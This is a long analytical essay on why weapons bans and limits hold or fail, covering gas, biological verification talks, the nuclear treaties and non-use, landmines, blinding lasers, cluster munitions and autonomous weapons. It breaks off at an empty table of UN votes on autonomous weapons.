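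Price's best evidence is the change in how governments defended the use of gas. In 1915 Germany argued that gas was no crueller than shellfire. During the debate on the Geneva Protocol, the American senator David Reed made much the same argument and complained that a ban would force soldiers to stab or blow up people they could have blinded for an hour. By the 1980s even a government using gas would not make that argument.

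The rival view is that armies gave up gas because it was not very useful. Price cites a 1928 book by M. W. Royse, who thought that the more effective a weapon is, the less likely the rules of war are to restrict it. The historian Bret Devereaux revived the argument in a 2020 essay, *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* He argues that fast-moving modern armies with masks and protective suits usually gain more from high explosives, while gas appeals to weaker armies fighting static wars. Price and Tannenwald reply that military establishments often judged gas favourably. But a weapon can be excellent for a particular task, such as clearing a cave, and still not be worth an army's money and training.

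Neither account fully explains why Germany and the Western Allies didn't use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation clearly mattered. Germany had nerve agents and wrongly suspected that the Allies did too. In July 1944 Winston Churchill told his military chiefs to study the use of gas against Germany and dismissed moral objections as absurd. They advised against it, mainly because they expected Germany to respond in kind and doubted that gas would be decisive. But Japan used gas repeatedly against Chinese troops, who had few masks and could not retaliate with gas.

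Price answers that armies were also unprepared for gas warfare, partly because of the taboo. His sources suggest that legal restraints were one reason Germany gave chemical weapons low priority. He and Tannenwald also point to the Pacific, where American forces did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, although it would have been very effective and Japan, they say, posed no threat of retaliation in kind. This example is slightly weaker than it looks, because until May 1945 Washington also had to consider whether using gas in the Pacific would start a gas war in Europe. After that, this concern no longer applied, and President Roosevelt, who had firmly opposed gas, was dead. The United States still did not use it, which suggests that fear of retaliation was not the only reason for its restraint.

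Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran from 1983, and in March 1988 it used them to kill thousands of Kurdish civilians in Halabja. Gas was useful against Iran's massed, poorly protected infantry, as the rival view would predict. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq faced well-equipped troops backed by nuclear powers and did not use gas, although American officers had expected it to.

The taboo better explains what Iraq said. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, then claimed a right to defend itself while still endorsing the general ban. In July 1988 its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans that they saw the matter differently because "you are living on a civilized continent". In BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price argues that Iraq's refusal to admit what it had done strengthened the idea that gas was aberrant. Other governments did little to punish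 Iraq at the time, but the war led to a UN procedure for investigating alleged use and helped revive negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. *The World's Red Line* (Price, 2013) observes that the attack provoked the United States and others to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. That October, *Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price, 2013) argued that the attack was reinforcing the taboo on chemical weapons, since both sides denied responsibility and governments widely condemned it.

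Investigators from the UN and the OPCW found that Syrian government forces were dropping chlorine by spring 2014 and used sarin again in April 2017, killing more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. OPCW members, who can outvote Russia, responded in 2018 by giving the agency the power to identify who was responsible for an attack. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but the government stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

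The reports from Ukraine mostly concern milder agents. In May 2024 the US State Department concluded that Russian forces had used tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of fortified positions. The OPCW has since found tear gas in samples from the front line, without saying who used it. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services said Russia's use of such agents was widespread and increasing. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons itself.

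If the American conclusion is correct, Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, broke a ban after spending two decades dismantling its own arsenal to comply with it. The alleged use fits Devereaux's argument well, because the front is static and gas can force soldiers into the open. The choice of agents may also reflect the taboo. Nobody has shown that Russia used nerve agents on the battlefield, and tear gas is the one agent for which the "no gas" rule is unclear, since police forces use it legally. The United States used tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam while insisting that this was not chemical warfare.

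### Trying to add verification

In the 1990s members of the biological convention began negotiating a legally binding protocol with declarations and site visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. Serious work resumed only after members set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the convention. The group's mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures", according to *The eighth session of the Working Group* (United Nations, 2026).

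On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump surprised diplomats by telling the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". He thinks the speech was a useful political opening, but that AI cannot solve the verification problem by itself.

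The United States has added little since the speech. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* recounts that no plan followed, and that American officials finally discussed the idea at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. They listed many possible uses of AI, such as helping states fill in their voluntary reports and screening DNA orders. The main speaker there mentioned verification briefly at the end and did not link it to AI. On the same day, Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting.

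By the end of August 2026 the working group had provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of its draft report, according to a calculation by the convention's UN support office reported in CBW Events. This overstates its progress, because no part of the text counts unless every member accepts the whole. In August the United States was still questioning the words "legally binding", and Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions.

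Some of the hardest disputes concern a positive goal in the same treaty, the Article X promise to cooperate on peaceful biology. Importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them equipment, while exporting countries want to keep control over what they sell. The draft would create one body for scientific advice and another for cooperation, through decisions with parallel wording. The mechanisms for the ban and for cooperation therefore both await the same vote.

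The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance. The draft before them would create another working group, open to all members, to develop verification measures that might or might not be binding. It would not create inspectors. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that if members fail to agree even on this, they will be back where they were in 2021.

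## Nuclear weapons: the ban on spread, the promise to disarm and the record of non-use

Armies have used chemical weapons many times since governments first banned them, but none has used a nuclear weapon since August 1945. Yet no nuclear-armed state has joined a treaty that bans the use of nuclear weapons outright. Nuclear treaties mostly deal with who may own the weapons, how many they may own and whether they may test them. Some of these rules are bans, several are numerical limits and one is a goal.

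### Two promises in one treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. Articles I and II ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Article III backs up the ban by requiring members without the weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material, to check that none of it goes into bombs. The treaty provides no similar way to check that members keep the promise in Article VI to negotiate towards disarmament.

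The ban has done much better than many people expected. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries. There were four at the time, and there are nine now, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook.

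But the treaty is not the only reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan wanted them and never joined, so the treaty never bound them. Most of its 191 members could not have built a bomb, or had no enemy that would justify the expense. Countries with both the means and a motive are more informative, and many of them had other reasons to stop. South Korea and Taiwan both worked secretly towards a bomb in the 1970s, and gave up mainly because the United States, which protected them, insisted. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs before joining in 1991, as the Cold War and apartheid were ending.

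Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for this selection effect statistically and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is plausible because inspections make a secret programme riskier, and the treaty gave the United States a rule to cite when it pressured its allies.

North Korea is the clearest failure. It joined the treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and that it needed only the one remaining day of notice. It tested a bomb in 2006, and SIPRI estimates that it now has around 60 warheads. The United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*),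 but this has had no visible effect on North Korea's arsenal.

When governments signed the treaty in 1968, including the promise to disarm in Article VI, the world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads. The total rose for the next 18 years, to about 70,000 in 1986. By January 2026 it had fallen to an estimated 12,187, more than 80 percent below the peak. The promise would have looked like a fraud in 1986, though by 2010 it might have looked like a slow success. The timing suggests that the end of the Cold War caused most of the decline.

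The decline has nearly stopped. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they retired earlier (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026). The number available for use rose by about 130 in 2025, to 9,745. China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that he had ordered an increase in France's arsenal.

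No court has ruled on whether any of this breaches Article VI. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the duty to negotiate disarmament requires states to conclude negotiations as well as start them. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear devices, sued all nine nuclear-armed states in 2014. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, and the court dismissed them in 2016, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

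The ban on spread has the better record, but most of the states it binds never had nuclear weapons, while the promise to disarm in Article VI mainly burdens the five that do. As Donald Trump said of nuclear weapons in November 2026, "It's not an easy thing to do – give them up." The Security Council has also backed the ban with heavy sanctions on North Korea and Iran, while those five states all hold vetoes there. If the treaty had required the five to disarm by a fixed date and forbidden nobody else to arm, disarmament would probably still have failed.

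Comparing how the same five countries have treated Articles I and VI avoids some of these differences. None of them is known to have given a finished nuclear weapon to another country since joining. That is better than their record on disarmament, but they had little wish to share weapons anyway. They have also interpreted Article I loosely. The United States keeps nuclear bombs at European bases for allied pilots to drop in a war, and argues that this is not a transfer as long as Americans control the bombs until a war begins. Russia says it has stationed nuclear weapons in Belarus.

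The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it. They agreed in 1995 to extend it indefinitely, but the review that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to produce no agreed document. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important reason was a draft sentence about the ban on spread, which said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites under IAEA inspection. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward.

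SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, called the failure a blow to the "grand bargain" in which other states forgo nuclear weapons if those that have them move towards disarmament. The dispute over Iran does not fit that description well. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that a single regional issue caused the deadlock, as in 2015 and 2022. The 2015 dispute was about a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 dispute was about a Ukrainian nuclear power plant under Russian occupation. Nearly every government at these meetings supports the ban in general, but this did not help them agree on what to write about Iran.

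The failed conferences leave members' legal obligations intact, and Iran's experience may do more damage to the ban. A government that has promised not to build a bomb and is then attacked by two nuclear-armed states may conclude that North Korea made the better choice by building one. SIPRI reports that influential people, including some world leaders, now promote nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack.

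### Ceilings

A numerical limit differs from both a ban and a goal because it lets states keep a weapon up to an agreed number. A country below that number can comply by doing nothing, while a country above it has to dismantle weapons. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was the last such treaty on their long-range nuclear forces. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, plus 100 launchers in reserve.

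Both sides more or less kept to the limit of 1,550 warheads even as the treaty broke down, although Schelling's reasoning about focal points would predict trouble for such an arbitrary number. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In early 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, and both countries stopped exchanging data. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though it thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

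New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits informally for another year. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, as Liang (2026) recounts in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The United States wanted a new treaty that covered Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to take part, saying that the two largest nuclear powers should cut first. Six days after the treaty expired, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did.

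This left the two countries without a binding limit on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time since 1972. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that their deployed arsenals could nearly double if both sides loaded as many warheads as their missiles and bombers can carry, although it considers a full increase highly unlikely. Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, and the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

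The limits may have lasted partly because they required little change from either country. Both had planned their new weapons on the assumption that the numbers would stay roughly the same, so neither had many extra missiles waiting. Downs and colleagues warn about this kind of shallow agreement.

A ban can end before a ceiling does, as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty did. It banned a whole class of missiles, and the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, with inspectors watching. Russia later developed a cruise missile that the United States and its NATO allies said broke the ban, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. The ban had been easier to police than a ceiling would have been, as Secretary of State Shultz had expected, but catching Russia did not bring it back into compliance. The United States also had another reason to leave, because China had never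 joined the treaty and had built large numbers of such missiles.

### A total ban without the nuclear powers

Frustration with Article VI led many governments to try a complete prohibition. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, bans making, testing, owning, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, counts 101 states that support the treaty, presumably including some that have signed but not ratified it. They make up just over half the world's countries and include none of the nine with nuclear weapons.

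The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) has changed very little about who has nuclear weapons, because almost every member had already renounced them under the NPT. Its supporters hope to make the weapons shameful enough that public opinion and investors will eventually push the nuclear powers to give them up. That takes decades, if it works at all. The history of chemical weapons is somewhat encouraging, since the early bans on gas also required little of their members. But most powers had signed those bans, while no nuclear-armed state has joined the TPNW. By the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union both had reasons to want their chemical stockpiles gone, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states shows a similar wish to give up its arsenal today.

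### The test ban

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, yet states have largely complied with it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lists 188 signatures and 179 ratifications as of September 2026. The treaty takes effect only when 44 specific states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed, and China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed without ratifying. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023.

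States had set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the treaty. Since 1998, when India and Pakistan held their last tests, only North Korea has openly tested a bomb, most recently in September 2017. It is hard to find another ban that powerful states have kept so well without being fully bound by it.

But they may not have given up much. The United States carried out more than half of those 2,000 tests and now checks its warheads with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. China tested only 45 times and would probably learn more from new explosions than the United States would. A universal halt therefore suits the United States, although the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because senators feared other countries would cheat.

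That fear has returned. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary quickly denied that explosions were planned, and none had taken place by late September 2026. The United States has also accused China and Russia of very small secret tests, including a Chinese one in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the head of an American group that campaigns for the treaty, calls the available seismic data on the alleged 2020 test inconclusive. If the treaty were in force, inspectors could visit the site at short notice.

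"No explosions" is a less clear focal point than it seems, because the rule is hard to verify for very small nuclear tests. The five nuclear powers in the NPT all take the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. But such a test can release so little energy that sensors miss it or cannot distinguish it from a chemical explosion.

### Why has nobody used one since 1945?

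Deterrence is the simplest explanation for the record of non-use. A state that uses a nuclear weapon against a nuclear-armed enemy, or that enemy's ally, risks nuclear retaliation. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that deterrence cannot be the full explanation, because nuclear-armed states have also held back against enemies that had no such weapons. Her main evidence comes from American decisions in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. She thinks popular movements, diplomacy at the United Nations and leaders' own moral views gradually changed how nuclear weapons were seen, from a bigger kind of bomb to something a civilised country does not use.

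Some American leaders disliked the growing taboo on atomic weapons. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed in a private meeting that it would somehow have to be destroyed. Tannenwald finds that by the Gulf War, officials hardly treated the weapons as a serious option.

Each of her cases has another possible explanation. In Korea the United States had few bombs to spare and worried about a Soviet attack on Europe. In the Gulf, General Colin Powell had his staff look into nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops, and concluded that a strike on even one dispersed armoured division would take a considerable number of weapons. The American-led coalition then won the ground war in 100 hours without them. Separating the taboo from these other explanations would require a war that nuclear weapons could have won and in which nobody could retaliate. Vietnam comes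 closest, since the United States accepted defeat there after losing about 58,000 people. Even so, American planners doubted that nuclear weapons would be much use in jungle warfare, and feared drawing in China.

Experiments on the public avoid part of this problem, because researchers can invent the war they need. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, gave a representative sample of American adults a mock news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria. The president could destroy it with conventional or nuclear missiles, and the expected civilian deaths were the same. The researchers randomly varied how likely the conventional strike was to succeed:

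| Chance of success, nuclear / conventional | Share preferring the nuclear strike |
| --- | --- |
| 90% / 90% | about 19% |
| 90% / 70% | nearly 40% |
| 90% / 45% | about 51% |

If people were indifferent between nuclear and conventional weapons, the first row should be near 50 percent, so there is some aversion to nuclear use. But halving the conventional strike's chance of success won over about a third of the sample to the nuclear strike, so these people did not treat nuclear use as unthinkable. Those who opposed the nuclear strike mostly worried about setting a precedent that others might follow against Americans.

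Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, posed a much harsher moral choice. In 2015 they asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a war that Iran had started by attacking an American aircraft carrier. The president could continue a ground invasion, in which about 20,000 American soldiers would die, or try to shock Iran into surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad. When the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, about 56 percent preferred to drop it. When it would kill two million, about 48 percent still preferred the bomb, and nearly 60 percent said they would approve if the president dropped it. In a third version, conventional bombing would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 67 percent preferred it to the invasion. The 11-point gap between support for conventional and nuclear bombing roughly measures how much the word "nuclear" matters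 when the death toll is the same.

Later studies gave mixed results. Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated the Iran experiment and found less support for the bombing when the survey first prompted people to think about the law and ethics of killing civilians. Koch and Wells (2021), in *Still Taboo?*, found that detailed information about what the bomb does to people also reduced support. But Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022), in *Kettles of Hawks*, ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found many people in each country willing to use nuclear weapons when they offered a military advantage.

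The experiments seriously weaken the idea that the public would stop a president from using nuclear weapons. They provide less evidence about what presidents themselves would do. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) examined records of 26 American government war games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the officials and experts playing them were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even in desperate situations. Real leaders also never get a reliable table of success rates, and they have to face the consequences of the precedent they set.

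The war in Ukraine has been the most serious recent test of nuclear non-use. In autumn 2022 Russian forces were retreating, Putin was hinting at nuclear use, and American officials took the danger seriously. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and no ally bound to defend it. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, but the United States had privately threatened severe consequences, and President Xi Jinping of China had publicly opposed nuclear threats. Xi's warning could support either shame or self-interest as the explanation for Russia's restraint, since Russia depended on Chinese trade and may have feared losing it more than it feared disgrace.

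On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) traces the sentence to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, and notes that the five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it 52 days before Russia invaded Ukraine. The three leaders also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that they set no date for it and announced no talks on cutting their arsenals. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

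## Landmines, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

Antipersonnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on them or trips a wire, are a better test of a ban than nuclear weapons, because most members of the nuclear treaties gave up little by joining. Landmines can cost as little as three dollars each, and almost every army had some when governments began to discuss a ban in the 1990s.

Those discussions began in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where states have also discussed blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. The convention dates from 1980 and has 128 members, including the United States, Russia and China. Most of its rules are in separate protocols, one for each kind of weapon, and members can add a protocol only by consensus. The first protocol bans weapons that injure mainly with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, such as bits of plastic. This ban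 was easy to agree on because armies had hardly any such weapons.

### Blinding lasers

In the early 1990s several armies were developing portable lasers that could permanently blind people from a kilometre or more away. A Chinese state company offered one for sale in 1995. The US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser for disabling optical sights, which could also blind anyone looking through them. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pressed for a ban, and CCW members adopted one in Vienna in October 1995.

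The ban is very narrow. Members may not use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness in people looking with the naked eye or through ordinary glasses. The protocol defines blindness as an irreversible loss of sight that leaves vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes. It doesn't ban developing or storing such weapons, and it doesn't provide for inspections. Armies can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and attack cameras or gunsights, even if these accidentally blind someone. "Dazzlers", which blind people temporarily, are also legal, as are the more powerful lasers that burn through drones.

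This narrow wording largely explains why the major powers accepted the ban. They could keep the military lasers they already relied on, and their armies could still stop enemy soldiers by dazzling or shooting them. Blinding lasers also threatened to hurt rich countries more than they helped, since a cheap one could end the career of a pilot who had cost millions to train. On 1 September 1995, six weeks before the conference adopted the ban, the Pentagon announced that it would not use lasers designed to blind people permanently. The Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser that October, although the new protocol arguably allowed it.

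The United States joined the protocol on blinding lasers in 2009, and its own policy came before the ban. *Humanitarian security regimes* (Garcia, 2015) instead treats it as a country that the ban influenced from outside, quoting an American statement about not wanting "to spend money developing weapons we are prohibited from using". The paper also quotes China's claim that this was the first time governments had outlawed an inhumane weapon before anyone used it, but governments had banned gas shells in 1899, when no army had them.

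The laser ban has lasted better than the gas ban did. Nobody has confirmed the use of a blinding laser in war since 1995, though the United States complained in 2018 that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two of its pilots. China denied it. Thirty years is a good record, but no army seems to have badly needed a blinding laser, so the ban has not yet been tested the way the gas ban was at Ypres.

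### The landmine ban

The conference that banned blinding lasers deadlocked on landmines. Its members met again in Geneva the next year and agreed on restrictions. Armies could keep using antipersonnel mines if metal detectors could find them. Outside marked and guarded minefields, at least 90 percent of the mines also had to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand could still work after 120 days. Governments could delay some of these requirements for nine years.

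*The Hague and Ottawa Conventions* (Rutherford, 1999) reports that a total ban on landmines never reached the agenda. The Conference on Disarmament did not help either. In 1997, countries led by Mexico kept landmines off its agenda, partly because they thought nuclear disarmament should come first. Mexico wanted a landmine ban, but expected one to take longer in a forum where any state could block it.

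Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, had already offered a way around the problem in October 1996, when he invited governments to return to Ottawa at the end of the following year and sign a total ban. They drafted it in Oslo under rules that allowed majority voting. They never held a vote, but Rutherford argues that the possibility of losing one deterred governments from proposing amendments that would weaken the ban.

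The United States came to Oslo with five demands, to be accepted or rejected as a package: an exception for Korea, a later start date, a different definition of an antipersonnel mine, stronger verification, and the right to withdraw in a national emergency. The other governments refused. Senator Patrick Leahy, who favoured the ban, argued that a treaty meant to stigmatise a weapon "cannot have different standards for different nations". In December 1997, 122 states signed the Ottawa treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

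This episode supports Schelling's idea that "none" is easier to agree on than "some". Engineers had to judge whether a mine was legal under the Geneva restrictions, while the Ottawa ban was simple enough to fit on a placard. If the negotiators had made an exception for Korea, they would have found it hard to refuse one to Finland or Pakistan.

They also left out inspections on purpose. Rutherford explains that they wanted to attract as many states as possible to make up for the absence of the great powers, and that few governments welcome inspectors. They could take this risk because a hidden store of landmines does not threaten a country's survival the way a hidden nuclear weapon does. He adds that most states that signed gave up nothing they needed for their defence. In 1996, a group of retired American generals, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition in the 1991 Gulf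 War, had said that even the United States could manage without antipersonnel mines.

So Downs and colleagues might well call the treaty shallow, but it did require some work from its members. They have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines and have very rarely laid new ones. Yemeni government forces laid mines in 2011, and in 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying them along their border, which Cambodia denied.

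The treaty also contains a positive goal, so we can compare a ban and a goal that have the same members. Each member has ten years to clear the mines already in its soil, and can ask for more time. Over 30 countries have finished, but roughly as many have not, and some have asked for several extensions. In 2014 members aimed to finish by 2025, as far as possible, but they missed that date. Members have done much better at destroying stockpiles, although Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines by more than a decade.

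Cost explains much of this difference. Destroying a stored mine costs a few dollars at most, while finding and removing one from a field costs hundreds. Destroying stockpiles is a duty to act, as clearance is, yet members mostly fulfilled it. This suggests that the amount of work a rule required mattered more than whether it was a ban or a goal.

Casualties fell for the first 15 years or so. The campaign's annual survey, the Landmine Monitor, recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999, and about 3,500 in 2013. The early figures are probably too low, because fewer people were counting, so the true fall may have been larger. The treaty deserves some of the credit, along with the end of wars in countries such as Angola and Cambodia. Casualties then rose again, to 6,279 in 2024. More than 2,000 of these were in Myanmar and about 1,000 in Syria,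 neither of which had joined the treaty. Armed groups that make their own mines also caused many of the 2024 casualties.

Supporters say the ban also restrains countries that never joined. An activist in Geneva told Garcia, "They may not join the treaty, but the treaty will join them." The number of countries making antipersonnel mines has fallen from more than 50 to about a dozen, and governments now rarely sell them openly. This is good evidence that the ban has some influence on countries outside it, since most arms makers would rather not produce something they can't export.

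The American evidence is weaker than it appears because the restraint began before the treaty. The United States has hardly used antipersonnel mines since 1991 and hasn't exported them for profit since 1992. Later policy changed with the president. Barack Obama limited American use to Korea, Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022, then sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in November 2024. Russia has shown no sign of restraint and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022.

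### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Many fail to explode when they land, and they kill civilians for years afterward, much as landmines do. In 2006, CCW members couldn't agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway started separate talks. Governments adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008, and 94 of them signed it in Oslo that December.

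Russia, China and the United States, which Garcia lists as the largest producers, again stayed out of the treaty banning cluster munitions. In 2011 the United States backed a weaker CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. This time states that had joined the stronger treaty blocked the protocol, partly because they thought it would make newer cluster munitions seem acceptable.

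Members of the cluster treaty finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023, about 1.5 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. Both the cluster and landmine treaties ban a weapon outright, and governments negotiated both outside the CCW in less than two years, but only about 110 states have joined the cluster treaty, compared with more than 160 for landmines. The cluster treaty is 11 years younger, which may explain part of the gap, but military value is probably the larger reason. Garcia notes that cluster munitions, unlike landmines, were vital to NATO armies' plans. They also cost much more to make, so banning them threatened more profitable business. Finland, Poland, Estonia and Latvia never joined the cluster treaty.

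### Leaving before a war

Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty banning cluster munitions. It gave notice in September 2024 and left on 6 March 2025. It had no cluster munitions, but its government argued that Russia was using them in Ukraine and that Lithuania should not rule out any weapon it might need to defend itself.

Twelve days later, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa treaty. They said the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that their armies needed more freedom to choose their weapons. They also promised to keep following the laws of war, including those that protect civilians. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, announced in April that his country would leave too. He said there was no immediate threat, but that Russia was a long-term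 danger to all of Europe.

| Country | Gave notice of withdrawal | Left the Ottawa treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

These withdrawals cut membership by 3 percent, from 166 to 161. The five states that left were among the six NATO members with a land border with Russia or Belarus. Norway, the sixth, stayed, arguing that the stigma on landmines was worth protecting. The ban therefore lost most of the members with the strongest reason to want landmines, which is much more worrying than the size of the overall loss.

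The ban had an effect even on the countries that later withdrew. Finland stayed out until 2012 because it valued landmines for defending its border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, but after joining it destroyed about a million of them. Poland destroyed a similar number. For about a decade, the treaty kept both countries from having a weapon that their armies would probably have kept otherwise. That changed after Russia invaded Ukraine, and in December 2025 Poland announced that it would start making antipersonnel mines again.

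The treaty's exit rules may have encouraged governments to leave early. A withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but if the country is at war at that point, the withdrawal is delayed until the war ends. The drafters wanted the ban to hold in wartime, when it would matter most. But the rule also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to withdraw while it is still at peace.

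Ukraine joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2006 but still had millions of Soviet mines that it was supposed to have destroyed by 2010. In June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree to withdraw, and the next month Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty. It argued that Russia had never accepted the ban and was using mines on a huge scale, so obeying the treaty put Ukraine at an unfair disadvantage. Several members objected that the treaty does not allow suspension. They were probably right about the law, but it would be hard to persuade a country fighting off an invasion to give up a weapon its enemy uses every day.

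### Autonomous weapons

CCW members have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014, at first in informal meetings of experts. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which despite its name is open to diplomats from every member state. A draft from the group, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

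Some weapons already fit that description. Since around 1980, warships have carried guns that, in automatic mode, track and shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. Few governments want to give these up. Most supporters of a treaty therefore propose to forbid some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The regulations might limit what a weapon can attack and where and for how long it can operate, and might require that a person be able to switch it off.

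The difficulty is deciding which weapons to forbid. The ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. A narrower ban would cover only weapons that cannot be used in line with the laws of war, but using such weapons is already illegal. In 2018 China suggested an even narrower definition, under which a lethal autonomous weapon had to meet several criteria, including that it strikes indiscriminately and cannot be switched off. Militaries would have no good reason to want such a weapon, so a ban on it could gain very broad support without changing what they do.

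The second half of the proposal, regulating the other autonomous weapons, is closer to a goal than to a prohibition. To keep human control over them, an army has to train people, test software and give operators enough time to decide.

The UN General Assembly has voted on the subject every year since 2023:

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
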